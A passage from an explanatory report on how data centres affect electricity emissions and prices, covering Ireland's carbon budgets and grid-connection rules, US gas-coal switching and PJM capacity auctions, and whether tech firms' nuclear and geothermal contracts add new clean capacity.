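Irish law also limits the country's own emissions, and cuts elsewhere in Europe, such as at a Polish coal plant, don't count towards that limit. The national carbon budget allowed 295 million tonnes of greenhouse gases from 2021 to 2025, and provisional figures show that Ireland used 99.6 per cent of it. The budget for 2026 to 2030 is 200 million tonnes. It covers the whole economy, including power stations that already hold European permits.

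The government has also divided the budget into ceilings for each sector. Electricity slightly exceeded its ceiling of 40 million tonnes for 2021 to 2025. The council's projections imply that the sector has about 20 million tonnes for the next five years, which would last a little over three years at the 2025 rate of emissions. If data centres raise electricity emissions further, another sector, such as farming or transport, will have to emit less, or Ireland will miss its national target. The law deducts any excess over a national budget from the next one. According to the council, neither the law nor government policy makes clear what happens when a single sector exceeds its ceiling.

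If the European cap is fixed, a national limit on power stations may do little to reduce total emissions, because others will use the permits Ireland doesn't. The limit has more effect if the reserve cancels some of those unused permits. National limits can also make it politically easier for the EU to tighten the cap later, because a country that has already replaced its gas plants has less reason to resist. Ireland is still bound by its own budgets, which are the reason Daly considers the growth of data centres a threat to climate policy.

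### The new rules for connecting data centres

In 2021 the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), Ireland's energy regulator, made new data-centre connections conditional on applicants providing enough generation or storage to cover their own demand. This condition and the shortage of grid capacity around Dublin led to what *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes as a de facto moratorium. The CRU ended it with new rules published on 12 December 2025.

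The law firm Arthur Cox summarises them in Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025). There are two main requirements:

- **Own generation.** A data centre with a connection of 10 megavolt-amperes or more (roughly 10 megawatts) must provide power plants or storage that can match its maximum demand. These must be on the site or electrically close to it, and they must sell into the wholesale market. Sites between 1 and 10 megavolt-amperes need their own generators, and smaller ones are exempt.
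- **Additional renewables.** Every data centre above 1 megavolt-ampere must match at least 80 per cent of its annual consumption with electricity from new or fully rebuilt renewable plants in the Republic of Ireland. It has six years from the start of operation to do so.

The first requirement protects other customers from power cuts. The generators don't have to run all the time but must be available when the grid is short of power. Most will probably burn gas, since batteries cannot cover a long spell of calm weather. Small gas generators are less efficient than large power stations, and Daly assumes they emit 600 grams per kilowatt-hour, 50% more than a gas plant on the grid.

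The second requirement is meant to ensure that new data centres are matched by new clean power. A data centre that draws a constant 100 megawatts uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year and would need 701 gigawatt-hours of new renewable electricity to comply. At the average output of Irish wind farms in 2025, that would take about 315 megawatts of turbines, but Ireland connected only 185 megawatts of new wind power in all of 2025. Solar farms could supply part of the total, and newer turbines produce more than the average, but a few large data centres could still use most of what Ireland builds. If planning permission continues to limit construction, they would be using wind farms that could have served other customers, even though every plant meets the regulator's definition of additional.

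The council criticises the rule. It had recommended that new data centres match all of their consumption with renewable power, and that developers secure the renewable plants before opening them. The regulator required 80 per cent and set no interim targets for the six years. If gas plants supplied the 100-megawatt site throughout that time, it would cause about 350,000 tonnes of emissions a year. Once new wind power matched 80 per cent of the site's consumption and displaced an equal amount of gas power, net emissions would fall to about 70,000 tonnes a year.

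That calculation also depends on matching wind purchases to electricity use over a whole year. A data centre may buy more wind power than it needs on a stormy night and use gas power during a calm week, and the annual totals will still balance. The rules don't generally require data centres to use less power when there is little wind, although grid operators may ask them to in individual cases.

Wind developers are more positive. Energymagz reports that they expect the rules to make demand more certain and long-term contracts easier to get. Much depends on how many data centres companies build. The grid and gas operators have found potential for 5.8 gigawatts of new demand. If that demand were constant, it would total about 51 terawatt-hours a year, one and a half times Ireland's metered consumption in 2025. Much of it may never appear, and a parliamentary committee heard a more modest projection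 that data centres would account for about 35 per cent of electricity demand by 2035 (The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026)).

The regulator is already concerned about gas demand. It found that 17 planned data centres would need as much gas as six large power stations or 2.6 million homes (The Irish Times, *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas*, 2026). Ireland may run short of gas in extremely cold weather, so data centres are to get cheaper gas if they accept possible interruptions to their supply.

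Three environmental groups have challenged the connection rules in court. They argue in ClientEarth's *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision* (2026) that the rules break Irish and European law and would tie Ireland to fossil gas for years. In its decision paper, quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Even when it’s not about data centres it’s about data centres*, the regulator says climate law does not give it a sufficient legal basis to require specific emissions cuts from applicants. In February 2026, however, Ireland's Supreme Court confirmed in a wind farm case that courts can enforce public bodies' duty to act, as far as practicable, consistently with the country's climate objectives. The High Court began hearing the challenge in November 2026. The regulator's lawyers denied any breach and argued that its main role is to protect the security of the electricity supply, according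 to The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026).

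## The United States: data centres and the prices of coal, gas and electricity

The United States has no national cap on emissions from power stations, though some states run their own schemes. In most of the country, burning coal and gas to power data centres therefore adds to total emissions unless others burn less, which depends mainly on prices. A large new customer can change which power stations run, whether coal or gas is cheaper, and what everybody else pays for electricity.

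American data centres used 256 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 6 per cent of the country's electricity, according to a think tank's count reported in *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%* (Storrow, 2026).

### How grid operators choose which plants run

At any moment, a grid operator runs the plants with the lowest running costs first and adds more expensive ones until supply matches demand. This is called dispatch. Running cost is mostly fuel and leaves out the cost of building the plant, so wind and solar come first. Here is an illustrative grid:

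| Plants | Capacity | Running cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar | 20 GW | Almost nothing |
| Nuclear | 20 GW | $10 |
| Efficient gas | 30 GW | $21 |
| Coal | 30 GW | $25 |
| Older gas | 20 GW | $30 |

If demand is 80 gigawatts, the first three groups supply 70 and coal plants supply the other 10. Another 5 gigawatts of wind power would halve coal generation, but a new data centre drawing 5 gigawatts would bring it back to 10. If both arrive together, coal generation doesn't change.

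The most expensive plant running usually sets the price for all of them. When demand is 80 gigawatts, every generator receives $25 per megawatt-hour. If demand rises to 105 gigawatts, the older gas plants have to start up, and the price rises to $30 for all customers, including those whose use hasn't changed.

### When coal becomes cheaper than gas

The order of the plants depends on fuel prices. Suppose an efficient gas plant needs 7 units of fuel for each megawatt-hour and a coal plant needs 10.5. (A unit here is a million British thermal units, the measure of heat in which American companies price fuel.) If coal costs $2.40 a unit, a coal plant spends 10.5 × $2.40 = $25.20 on fuel. A gas plant spends the same when gas costs:

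$25.20 / 7 = $3.60 a unit

The gas plant runs before the coal plant only if gas costs less than $3.60. In practice, the switch between gas and coal is gradual, because some gas plants need more fuel than others to generate the same amount of electricity, and coal costs more the further it has to travel.

A coal plant emits about 1 tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and an efficient gas plant about 0.37 tonnes. A rise in the gas price from $3.50 to $3.70 could therefore almost triple the emissions from a megawatt-hour by switching its source from gas to coal, even if electricity use doesn't change.

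### Fuel-market leakage and its reverse

The fuel-market leakage described at the start also has a simple formula. Suppose a buyer who uses 1 per cent of a country's gas stops buying it, and the price falls by p per cent. Producers respond by cutting output by S × p per cent, where S is the elasticity of supply. Other buyers take D × p per cent more, where D is the elasticity of their demand. The price settles when the two responses together make up for the lost customer:

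S × p + D × p = 1

Total burning falls by S × p, which is S/(S + D) of the amount the first buyer gave up. With S = 1 and D = 0.5, it falls by two-thirds of that amount, and other buyers burn the remaining third. If supply is half as responsive (S = 0.5), other buyers burn half of the amount given up.

Extra demand works in reverse. When a data centre causes a power station to burn one more unit of gas, the price of gas rises and other buyers use a third of a unit less, so total burning increases by two-thirds of a unit. Whether that reduction by other buyers helps the climate depends on what they do instead.

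For example, generating a megawatt-hour for a data centre takes 7 units of gas, which emit 0.37 tonnes. Other buyers give up 2.3 of those units. If they are factories that produce less as a result, the net increase in emissions is 0.25 tonnes. If they are power companies that switch to coal plants, the data centre's gas use leads them to burn 3.5 units of coal, and the net increase is 0.58 tonnes.

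Price changes spread further for coal than for gas. Coal is fairly cheap to ship, so when American power stations burn less of it, overseas buyers can take some of the coal that is left. Exporters have to liquefy gas and ship it in special tankers, and if the export terminals are already full, overseas buyers cannot take any more, however far the American price falls. Leakage then has to come from other buyers in North America, at least until companies build more terminals.

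The American coal forecasts for 2026 contain a hint of leakage. The US Energy Information Administration expects power stations to use 8 per cent less coal than in 2025, but mines to produce only about 2 per cent less (EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026)). If power stations normally take about three-quarters of the coal, their cut equals about 6 per cent of production. Rising exports may account for part of the difference, but so may changes in stockpiles, and foreign buyers may want more American coal for reasons unrelated to its price.

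### Gas prices and coal generation since 2024

Coal generation rose in 2025 and is falling again in 2026. The table combines 2024 figures from EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2025) with later figures from the October 2026 edition. The second row uses the 7 units of fuel from the example above.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark gas price, per unit | $2.20 | $3.53 | $3.48 | $3.16 |
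| Fuel cost of an efficient gas plant, per megawatt-hour | $15 | $25 | $24 | $22 |
| Exports of liquefied gas, billion cubic feet a day | 12 | 15 | 18 | 19 |
| Gas, share of generation | 42% | 40% | 40% | 39% |
| Coal, share of generation | 16% | 17% | 16% | 15% |

The changes in 2025 are consistent with power companies switching from gas to coal. The price of gas rose 60 per cent, an efficient gas plant lost nearly all of its cost advantage over coal, and coal gained some of the share of generation that gas lost.

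Data centres were probably a minor cause of the higher gas price. A billion cubic feet of gas a day can generate about 54 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. The extra gas exported in 2026 compared with 2024, about 6 billion cubic feet a day, could therefore have generated about 320 terawatt-hours a year, more than all American data centres used in 2025.

The EIA's figures for the commercial sector give a rough upper limit on the growth in data centres' demand. The sector includes most data centres, along with shops, offices and hospitals, and the agency expects it to account for just under 50 terawatt-hours, or 63 per cent, of the growth in electricity sales in 2026. If gas plants generated all of that electricity, they would need about 0.9 billion cubic feet of gas a day, less than a third of the growth in gas exports that year.

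The United States produces roughly 120 billion cubic feet of gas a day. With a supply elasticity (S) of 1 and a demand elasticity (D) of 0.5, extra demand of 0.9 billion cubic feet a day would raise the price by about 0.5 per cent, or 2 cents a unit. Over a few weeks, neither producers nor buyers can adjust much. If both elasticities were a tenth as large, the same demand would raise the price by about 18 cents. A third of the extra gas would still come from other buyers, because that share depends only on the ratio of the two elasticities.

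Weather can change gas prices faster than data centres do. In December 2025 the EIA raised its forecast for the winter gas price by more than 40 cents in a single month, mainly because December was colder than it had expected.

The energy crisis in the Middle East may have helped to keep American gas cheap. In February 2026, before fighting closed the Strait of Hormuz to most tankers, the EIA expected gas to average $4.31 in 2026 and crude oil $58 a barrel. By October it expected $3.48 for gas and $96 for oil. Gas was cheaper than forecast even though exports of liquefied gas were higher than the agency had expected, mainly because production grew by 4.5 billion cubic feet a day, enough to cover the growth in both exports and data centres. More than a third of the extra gas came from the Permian basin of Texas and New Mexico, where most gas is a by-product of oil. Expensive oil may therefore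 have added to the supply of gas, although new pipelines and a rising proportion of gas in the wells' output also contributed.

### Whether data centres are keeping coal plants open

In March 2026, *Soaring U.S. electricity demand boosts gas-fired generation and revives coal-fired plants* (Jaffe, 2026) reported an EIA analysis which found that record demand had given coal plants a reprieve. American electricity use had grown by only 0.1 per cent a year from 2005 to 2019 but by 1.7 per cent a year since 2020. S&P Global summarises an earlier EIA forecast that coal generation would rise by 23 per cent between 2024 and 2026 in the territory of PJM, the company that runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. This territory includes Virginia's large cluster of data centres.

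By September the EIA expected gas to supply most of PJM's growth in 2026 and national coal generation to fall by 8 per cent. The November forecast showed the same trend, with renewables meeting most of the growth in demand (Walton, 2026, *As coal burn declines, rising power demand will be primarily met*).

Delaying a coal plant's closure does not necessarily mean that more coal is burned, because the owner may run the plant only during a few weeks of extreme weather. The federal government has also ordered several plants to stay open past their planned closing dates. These delays can raise later emissions, because a plant that is still open can run more whenever gas becomes expensive.

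The EIA's percentages for 2026 translate into roughly these amounts, given that the country generated about 4,275 terawatt-hours in 2025:

| Source | Change in 2026 | Change in terawatt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | −8% | −58 |
| Gas | +2% | +34 |
| Solar | +21% | +63 |
| Wind | +7% | +33 |

Generation from coal and gas falls by about 24 terawatt-hours. It could have fallen by about 74 if commercial demand had not grown by nearly 50 and the same new wind and solar farms had still been built. Without those farms, it would have risen.

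Gas and renewable generation both grew in the summer of 2026. From June to September, gas plants generated a record 722 terawatt-hours, 4 per cent more than a year earlier, while renewable generation rose by 13 per cent to 380 terawatt-hours, according to EconoTimes' *US natural gas power generation hits summer record, EIA says* (2026). Renewables grew by about 44 terawatt-hours and gas by about 28. Part of the growth met demand for air conditioning in a hot summer.

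Clean power's share of the growth in generation is larger over a longer period. *PJM lags badly in renewable, battery buildout, consumers pay the price* (2026), by IEEFA, a research institute that favours a move away from fossil fuels, cites government estimates that wind and solar will supply 93.7 per cent of the increase in generation through 2027. Because this figure is for net growth, gas generation could still rise by replacing coal.

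### The effect on American emissions

The EIA expects US energy-related carbon dioxide emissions to fall by 1.7 per cent in 2026, or about 83 million tonnes. Most of the fall comes from burning less coal. People are also using less petrol and diesel, which the oil crisis has made more expensive. In 2027 the EIA expects emissions to fall by only 0.1 per cent, because higher emissions from gas-fired power stations and other uses of gas will almost offset a further decline in emissions from coal and oil.

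The growth in commercial electricity demand would add about 18 million tonnes to emissions in 2026 if efficient gas plants met all of it, and about 50 million if coal plants did. Without that growth, emissions would fall by between 2.1 and 2.7 per cent instead of 1.7. Data centres probably add close to 18 million tonnes or less, since they account for only part of the commercial growth and gas plants can usually raise their output. But these figures cover only one year's growth, and if data centres keep expanding at this rate, the effect will accumulate until new clean plants can meet the added demand.

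The calculation gives data centres no credit for clean plants they pay for. It also leaves out data centres' effect on fuel prices, which could increase emissions if power companies switch to coal.

The IEA projects that worldwide emissions associated with data centres will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or 2 per cent of emissions from electricity. That share is small because other electricity use is much larger. It does not measure how much world emissions would fall if data centres stopped growing, which would depend on which power plants cut their output in response.

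### Gas plants at data centres

Some developers are building their own gas plants to avoid waiting years for a grid connection. Spencer and colleagues expect 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants to be supplying data centres worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States. This capacity would meet only 9 to 20 gigawatts of data-centre demand. Gas turbines are available 85 to 95 per cent of the time, while data centres typically aim for at least 99.999 per cent, so a site that needs 1 gigawatt has to install 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts.

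The spare turbines make this electricity expensive. With turbines available 85 per cent of the time, it costs roughly $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour, compared with as little as $60 for large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana. Gas at $4 a unit accounts for only about $34 of that, at the 40 per cent efficiency that Spencer and colleagues assume. Even if the gas price doubled, the electricity would cost less than a fifth more, so these data centres would have little reason to use less gas, and other buyers would have to make more of the cuts.

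A company that expects to make large profits from AI may pay three times as much for power in order to open a data centre a year sooner, because its total costs rise by much less. Paying $200 per megawatt-hour instead of $60 adds about $1,200 a year for each kilowatt that the data centre uses constantly. The buildings and computers cost about $9,000 a year per kilowatt on the earlier estimate, so the total cost, including power, rises by about 13 per cent.

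However, on-site plants may not save time. Buyers who order a turbine now can wait five years or more. Spencer and colleagues found that by February 2026, construction had not begun on three-quarters of the 50 gigawatts of on-site capacity they could track by satellite, and about 5 per cent was complete.

The shortage also affects buyers outside AI. American customers ordered about 54 gigawatts of turbines in 2025. Roughly 10 per cent were clearly for data centres, and another 24 gigawatts were for states where data centres use a lot of power or are growing quickly. A power company that wants to replace a coal plant with a gas plant must join the same queue, which may keep the coal plant running for longer.

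If data centres use 70 per cent of their maximum power on average, the plants that Spencer and colleagues expect by 2030 would burn about 1.2 to 2.8 billion cubic feet of gas a day and emit 25 to 56 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Emissions per megawatt-hour would be about a fifth higher than from an efficient gas plant on the grid. New wind and solar farms elsewhere would not reduce these emissions, because a data centre without a grid connection can't buy their power. Many developers plan to connect to the grid later and keep their turbines as backup, which would make most of the emissions temporary.

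### Why capacity prices rose in PJM

Scarce power has led to on-site plants and also to higher prices for customers on the grid, which have caused the most conflict in PJM's region. The EIA forecasts that wholesale electricity prices there will rise by 41 per cent in 2026, compared with 11 per cent nationally, and that prices in the north-west will fall by 23 per cent. It attributes the national increase mainly to a severe winter storm and a hot summer.

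PJM buys electricity supply in two ways. One is the ordinary market for power, in which dispatch sets the price. The other is the capacity market, in which PJM pays the owners of power stations in advance to be available when demand is highest. It forecasts the peak, adds a reserve and holds an auction. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) contains the results:

| Year of supply | Price per megawatt per day | Total |
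|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $29 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $270 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325 | $16.4 billion |

The price rose ninefold between the first two auctions, although the region's reserve margin fell only from 20.4 to 18.5 per cent. When nearly every plant has already sold its capacity, a small increase in demand can raise the price a great deal, and all plants receive the higher price. Prices in the last three auctions would have been even higher without a temporary cap.

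The market monitor, an independent company that checks PJM's markets, attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centres, Utility Dive reports. That means they raised the total by 62 per cent, from $10.1 billion. Over the last four auctions, the monitor attributes $29.4 billion to data centres, or 46 per cent of the total. Much of this is for sites that companies have planned but not yet built.

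$6.3 billion spread over 67 million people is about $94 per person a year. Households will pay less than this per person on average, because businesses pay part of it. PJM points out that many suppliers own power stations or have long-term contracts, which protect them from the auction price.

The higher prices have attracted very little new supply so far. New plants and upgrades made up only 525 of the 138,318 megawatts in the latest auction, according to PJM (2026), and the region fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability target. PJM held the auction about 23 months before the power is due, which leaves little time to build anything. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), published by the state of New Jersey, says investors are wary because nobody knows how fast data centres will grow or how PJM will change its rules. The price cap may also discourage them.

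For now, most of the money from capacity auctions goes to existing plants. A coal plant with 1,000 megawatts of eligible capacity would have earned about $11 million for 2024/25 and will earn about $119 million for 2028/29, even if it hardly runs, which gives its owner a strong reason to delay closing it. Even so, coal capacity in the region's supply fell by 2,941 megawatts, or about 10 per cent, between the last two auctions, mainly because owners closed plants or converted them to gas.

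Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, put most of the blame on PJM itself. They rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and estimate that errors in PJM's version cost electricity customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research on data centres and energy, so it has clients in the industry.

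Both explanations can be right. The monitor estimates what the auctions would have cost without data centres under PJM's existing rules, while Boswall and his colleagues estimate what they would have cost with data centres but a better model. A shortage and a rule that makes shortages expensive each increase the other's effect on costs, so the two estimates can overlap and cannot simply be added.

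Howland (2026), in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*, reports that PJM's total wholesale costs, of which capacity is only a part, were $56.7 billion so far in 2026, 46 per cent more than a year earlier. Data centres accounted for 9 per cent of the total, or about $5.1 billion. Even if all of that cost were new, it would explain less than a third of the increase of about $18 billion.

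### When added demand lowers electricity prices

From 2019 to 2024, electricity prices after inflation fell in the US states where electricity use grew fastest and generally rose in those where it shrank, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study summarised by the American Public Power Association. *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), a later set of slides from the laboratory and the Brattle Group, notes that the presence of large data centres does not seem to alter this pattern.

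A comparison between states could be misleading if developers choose places where they expect electricity to stay cheap. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) tries to remove this bias with instrumental variables, a method that uses only the differences in data-centre growth caused by factors unrelated to local electricity prices. For 2015 to 2024, it finds that a 10 per cent increase in data-centre capacity lowered residential prices by about 0.4 per cent. If this relationship held for larger changes, doubling capacity would lower them by about 3 per cent. The effects on commercial and industrial prices were smaller.

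More demand can lower prices because much of an electricity bill pays for power lines and plants that cost the same however much people use them. Take a power company with $600 million a year in fixed costs, running costs of $40 per megawatt-hour and sales of 10 terawatt-hours. A data centre then adds 1 terawatt-hour:

| Situation | Average price per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $100 |
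| The company has spare plants and lines | $94.50 |
| It needs new ones that cost $120 million a year | $105.50 |
| It has enough plants, but tighter supply adds $10 to the market price of power | $104.50 |

In the second row, the data centre shares the old fixed costs and everyone pays less. In the third, it needs new equipment that costs more per megawatt-hour than the old, so prices rise. Prices would stay the same if the new equipment cost $60 million a year. If the data centre pays the full $120 million as well as its share of the old costs, other customers still pay the $94.50 price.

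The last row is closest to PJM's recent experience. The higher market price applies to all 11 terawatt-hours, and the extra cost exceeds the data centre's contribution to fixed costs. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) likewise finds that wholesale prices affect household bills more than the cost of strengthening the grid does. Rules that make data centres pay for their own grid connections therefore address only part of the increase in household bills.

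The favourable studies do not contradict the market monitor, because their data end in 2024 and PJM's high capacity prices took effect in June 2025. In the earlier period, many regions had spare plants and new supply was fairly cheap. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* warns that supply constraints could reverse its result. Nationally, there is still little sign of a price crisis. *Factors Impacting Retail Electricity Prices in the United States*, by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, finds that average retail prices in 2025, after inflation, were 3 per cent higher than in 2019 and 6 per cent lower than in 2010. It singles out PJM as an exception.

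The timing of a data centre's demand also matters. A grid needs enough plants and lines for its busiest hours, so steady use through the night helps pay for them without requiring more. A data centre that cuts its consumption during those hours may not need new capacity. PJM is preparing rules that would let large customers connect sooner if they agree to make such cuts.

In March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies promised at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centres. The monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, says they cannot keep this promise under PJM's current rules, because everyone buys capacity in the same auction at the same price. He wants data centres to contract for their own power stations or buy capacity in a separate auction, with 15-year contracts.

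PJM planned to hold its next regular auction in December 2026. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* that in November the monitor and official representatives of electricity customers asked PJM to wait until it had taken data centres out of the forecast. They argued that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily and would threaten grid reliability. Taking data centres out would lower the price for everyone else, but any data centres that do open would need their own power plants or have to accept interruptions when the grid is short of power.

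## Data-centre contracts for nuclear, geothermal, wind and solar power

PJM's market monitor wants new data centres to bring their own new power stations. Technology companies reply that they already pay for new supply through long-term contracts for clean electricity. Some of these contracts fund plants that nobody would otherwise have built or reopened, while others give a data centre the output of a plant that was already supplying other customers.

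Clean power is additional if it would not have existed without the buyer's contract:

additional clean power = clean generation with the contract − clean generation without it

A plant's generation under a data-centre contract is easy to measure, but what it would have generated without the contract can only be estimated, because that depends on what its owner would have done. For example, the owner of a profitable plant would have kept it running, while a developer with permits but no loan might have given up.

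### Amazon and the Susquehanna nuclear plant

In June 2025 Talen Energy agreed to supply Amazon's data centres with up to 1,920 megawatts from the 2,500-megawatt Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. Power Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA* describes a 17-year contract worth $18 billion. Deliveries rise to between 840 and 1,200 megawatts in 2029 and at least 1,680 in 2032, according to Utility Dive. Talen still included the contract in its long-term earnings in November 2026 (Talen Energy, *Talen Signs 750 MW Long-Term Capacity Agreement*, 2026).

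This deal fails the test because the reactors were already running and Talen had no reason to close them. Their licences last until 2042 and 2044, and in 2024 their electricity cost Talen less than $24 per megawatt-hour to produce, while the average wholesale price across PJM was about $34. The two companies said they would explore increasing the plant's output and building small reactors elsewhere in Pennsylvania, but they did not commit to either.

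Suppose one megawatt-hour from Susquehanna used to go to homes and shops in the region, and Amazon now buys it for a new data centre. Demand has risen by one megawatt-hour but Susquehanna generates no more than before, so the grid operator supplies the extra megawatt-hour from the next plant in the dispatch order. This emits 0.37 tonnes of carbon dioxide if the plant is an efficient gas plant, or about 1 tonne if it burns coal. The homes and shops now get a dirtier mix of electricity at a slightly higher price, while Amazon can report that its own power is free of emissions.

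Even so, the data centre causes the extra emissions, not the contract, unless the contract persuaded Amazon to build something it would not have built otherwise. If Amazon had opened the same data centre and bought ordinary grid power, the same gas plant would have run and emitted the same 0.37 tonnes per megawatt-hour. At the full 1,920 megawatts, the data centres would use 16.8 terawatt-hours a year. Efficient gas plants would emit about 6 million tonnes to replace that, not counting any response to higher fuel prices.

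Other customers must replace the same amount of nuclear power whether Amazon receives it through a direct connection to the Susquehanna plant or through the grid. Amazon originally planned to take much more of its power through the direct connection. Federal regulators rejected the larger connection, so Susquehanna will supply the PJM grid and Talen will act as Amazon's retail supplier, according to World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership*.

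### Plants that might have closed

There is a stronger case that Meta's contract for the Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois is additional. Clinton nearly closed in 2017 after years of losses, and a state subsidy funded by electricity customers has kept it open since. The subsidy ends in mid-2027. Meta will buy 1,121 megawatts for 20 years from June 2027, which the owner, Constellation (2025), says essentially replaces the subsidy. The plant's output will also increase by 30 megawatts. Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, argues that keeping and expanding existing plants is as useful as finding new sources.

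That is true of a plant that would otherwise have closed. If p is the probability that Clinton would have closed without Meta, the expected gain is:

additional capacity = 30 + p × 1,121 megawatts

| Probability of closure without the contract | Expected additional capacity |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30 MW |
| 25% | 310 MW |
| 100% | 1,151 MW |

Closure soon after 2027 looks unlikely. Electricity is worth more than it was in 2017, a federal tax credit supports existing reactors through 2032 when electricity prices are low, and Illinois could have renewed its subsidy. The risk of closure is greater over 20 years, especially because an old plant needs new investment to keep its licence. The additional capacity is therefore probably well above 30 megawatts but far below the plant's full output.

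Constellation cites an estimate by the Brattle Group that closing Clinton would add more than 34 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years. That is 1.7 million tonnes a year, or roughly 0.19 tonnes per megawatt-hour the plant generates. An efficient gas plant emits twice as much per megawatt-hour, so Brattle apparently expects cleaner sources to replace much of the lost output.

Data centres can also keep reactors open without signing a contract, because their demand raises the price the owners receive for electricity, as it does for coal plants.

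### Upgrades to existing reactors

Income from long contracts can also pay for better turbines, steam generators and control systems, which let an old reactor generate more electricity. In *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants*, Peterson Corio (2026) describes Google's 20-year contract with Constellation, which supports upgrades to 11 reactors. The upgrades are due to add 890 megawatts to PJM's grid by the end of 2032. Writing for Google, Peterson Corio argues that Constellation needs a guaranteed income before it will invest.

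World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to buy 2,700 megawatts from Constellation's existing plants for 15 years. About a quarter of the combined 3,590 megawatts is new. Constellation says the larger purchase will keep those plants economically viable, the same argument as for Clinton.

The upgrades will cost Constellation more than $4.3 billion, or about $4,800 per kilowatt. Power prices are high, so the company might have done some of them without Google's contract. Three weeks after the Google announcement, the federal government conditionally offered Constellation a loan of up to $5 billion for upgrades and modernisation at its plants in Illinois, Maryland and Pennsylvania (World Nuclear News' *US government loan to support Constellation uprates* (2026)). If both the contract and the loan were necessary,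 neither Google nor the government can take full credit for the new capacity.

Other recent deals vary in whether they add capacity. Amazon's contract for the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland is to add 190 megawatts and extend the plant's life. Oracle will subscribe to part of the output of Point Beach in Wisconsin and pay about $300 million in rising costs. That deal may lower other customers' bills but adds no capacity. In the second quarter of 2026, Constellation signed further contracts for about 920 megawatts with buyers it did not name, according to Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026).

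### Reopening closed reactors

Unit 1 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shut in 2019. (The 1979 accident happened in the neighbouring reactor.) In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power from Unit 1 for 20 years. Constellation, which has renamed it the Crane Clean Energy Center, expects all 835 megawatts to return in 2027. World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reports that the project is ahead of schedule and has a federal loan of $1 billion.

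Power from the reactor Microsoft contracted is much more likely to be additional than Susquehanna's. The reactor had produced nothing for five years when Microsoft signed, and its owner had begun to decommission it. At 90 per cent of full output, it would generate 6.6 terawatt-hours a year. A data centre that used the same amount would leave coal and gas generation roughly unchanged, whereas one that uses Susquehanna's existing power increases it.

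Two other closed plants are also preparing to restart. Google has a contract for Duane Arnold in Iowa, which would supply over 600 megawatts. Palisades in Michigan is the furthest along of the three, although its owner paused fuel loading after a fuel assembly tilted (Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026)). Palisades is also the only one without a contract with a big technology company. Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* names only Microsoft and Google as backers. Palisades has relied on state funding and a $1.5 billion federal loan, so enough public money can apparently revive a reactor without an AI company.

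All three plants closed largely because their electricity was too expensive. Replacing Duane Arnold with cheaper sources, including wind, was supposed to save Iowa customers $300 million. No commercial reactor is known to have generated power again after its owner began decommissioning it, so the restarts could still fail or be late.

| Buyer and plant | Existing output bought | New or restored capacity |
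|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Susquehanna | 1,920 MW | None committed |
| Meta, Clinton | 1,121 MW | 30 MW |
| Google, Constellation's plants in PJM | 2,700 MW | 890 MW |
| Microsoft, Three Mile Island | – | 835 MW |
| Google, Duane Arnold | – | Over 600 MW |

New and restored capacity makes up about 29 per cent of the total in these five deals. The share that depends on the deals would be higher if some of the running plants would have closed without them, and lower if governments or other buyers would have paid for the restarts and upgrades anyway.

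### Geothermal power and the case for early buyers

Most geothermal plants need hot water that occurs naturally underground, which limits them to a few places. Fervo Energy, an American company, drills down into hot rock and then sideways, cracks the rock and pumps water through it. Google signed a contract with Fervo in 2021, and a 3.5-megawatt pilot plant in Nevada began supplying the grid in 2023. In 2024 Google and the local power company, NV Energy, announced a plan to buy 115 megawatts from a larger Fervo plant. Google would pay the extra cost through a special tariff, so that other customers would not have to.

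A plant of that size would generate about 0.9 terawatt-hours a year, or 0.2 per cent of what the world's data centres used in 2025. The strongest argument for the deal is its possible effect on later plants. The cost of many technologies falls by a similar percentage each time total capacity doubles:

later cost = first cost × (1 − learning rate) ^ number of doublings

Going from 3.5 to 115 megawatts takes about five doublings. At an illustrative learning rate of 15 per cent per doubling, the cost would fall by 56 per cent. Adding 115 megawatts of solar panels would barely affect the price of solar power, because the world already has more than 2 million megawatts. A buyer who overpays for an early geothermal plant can therefore do more for the climate than one who gets a solar farm cheaply. If geothermal technology becomes cheap, power companies with no connection to AI will build it too,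 and they could avoid far more coal and gas than Google's own plants displace.

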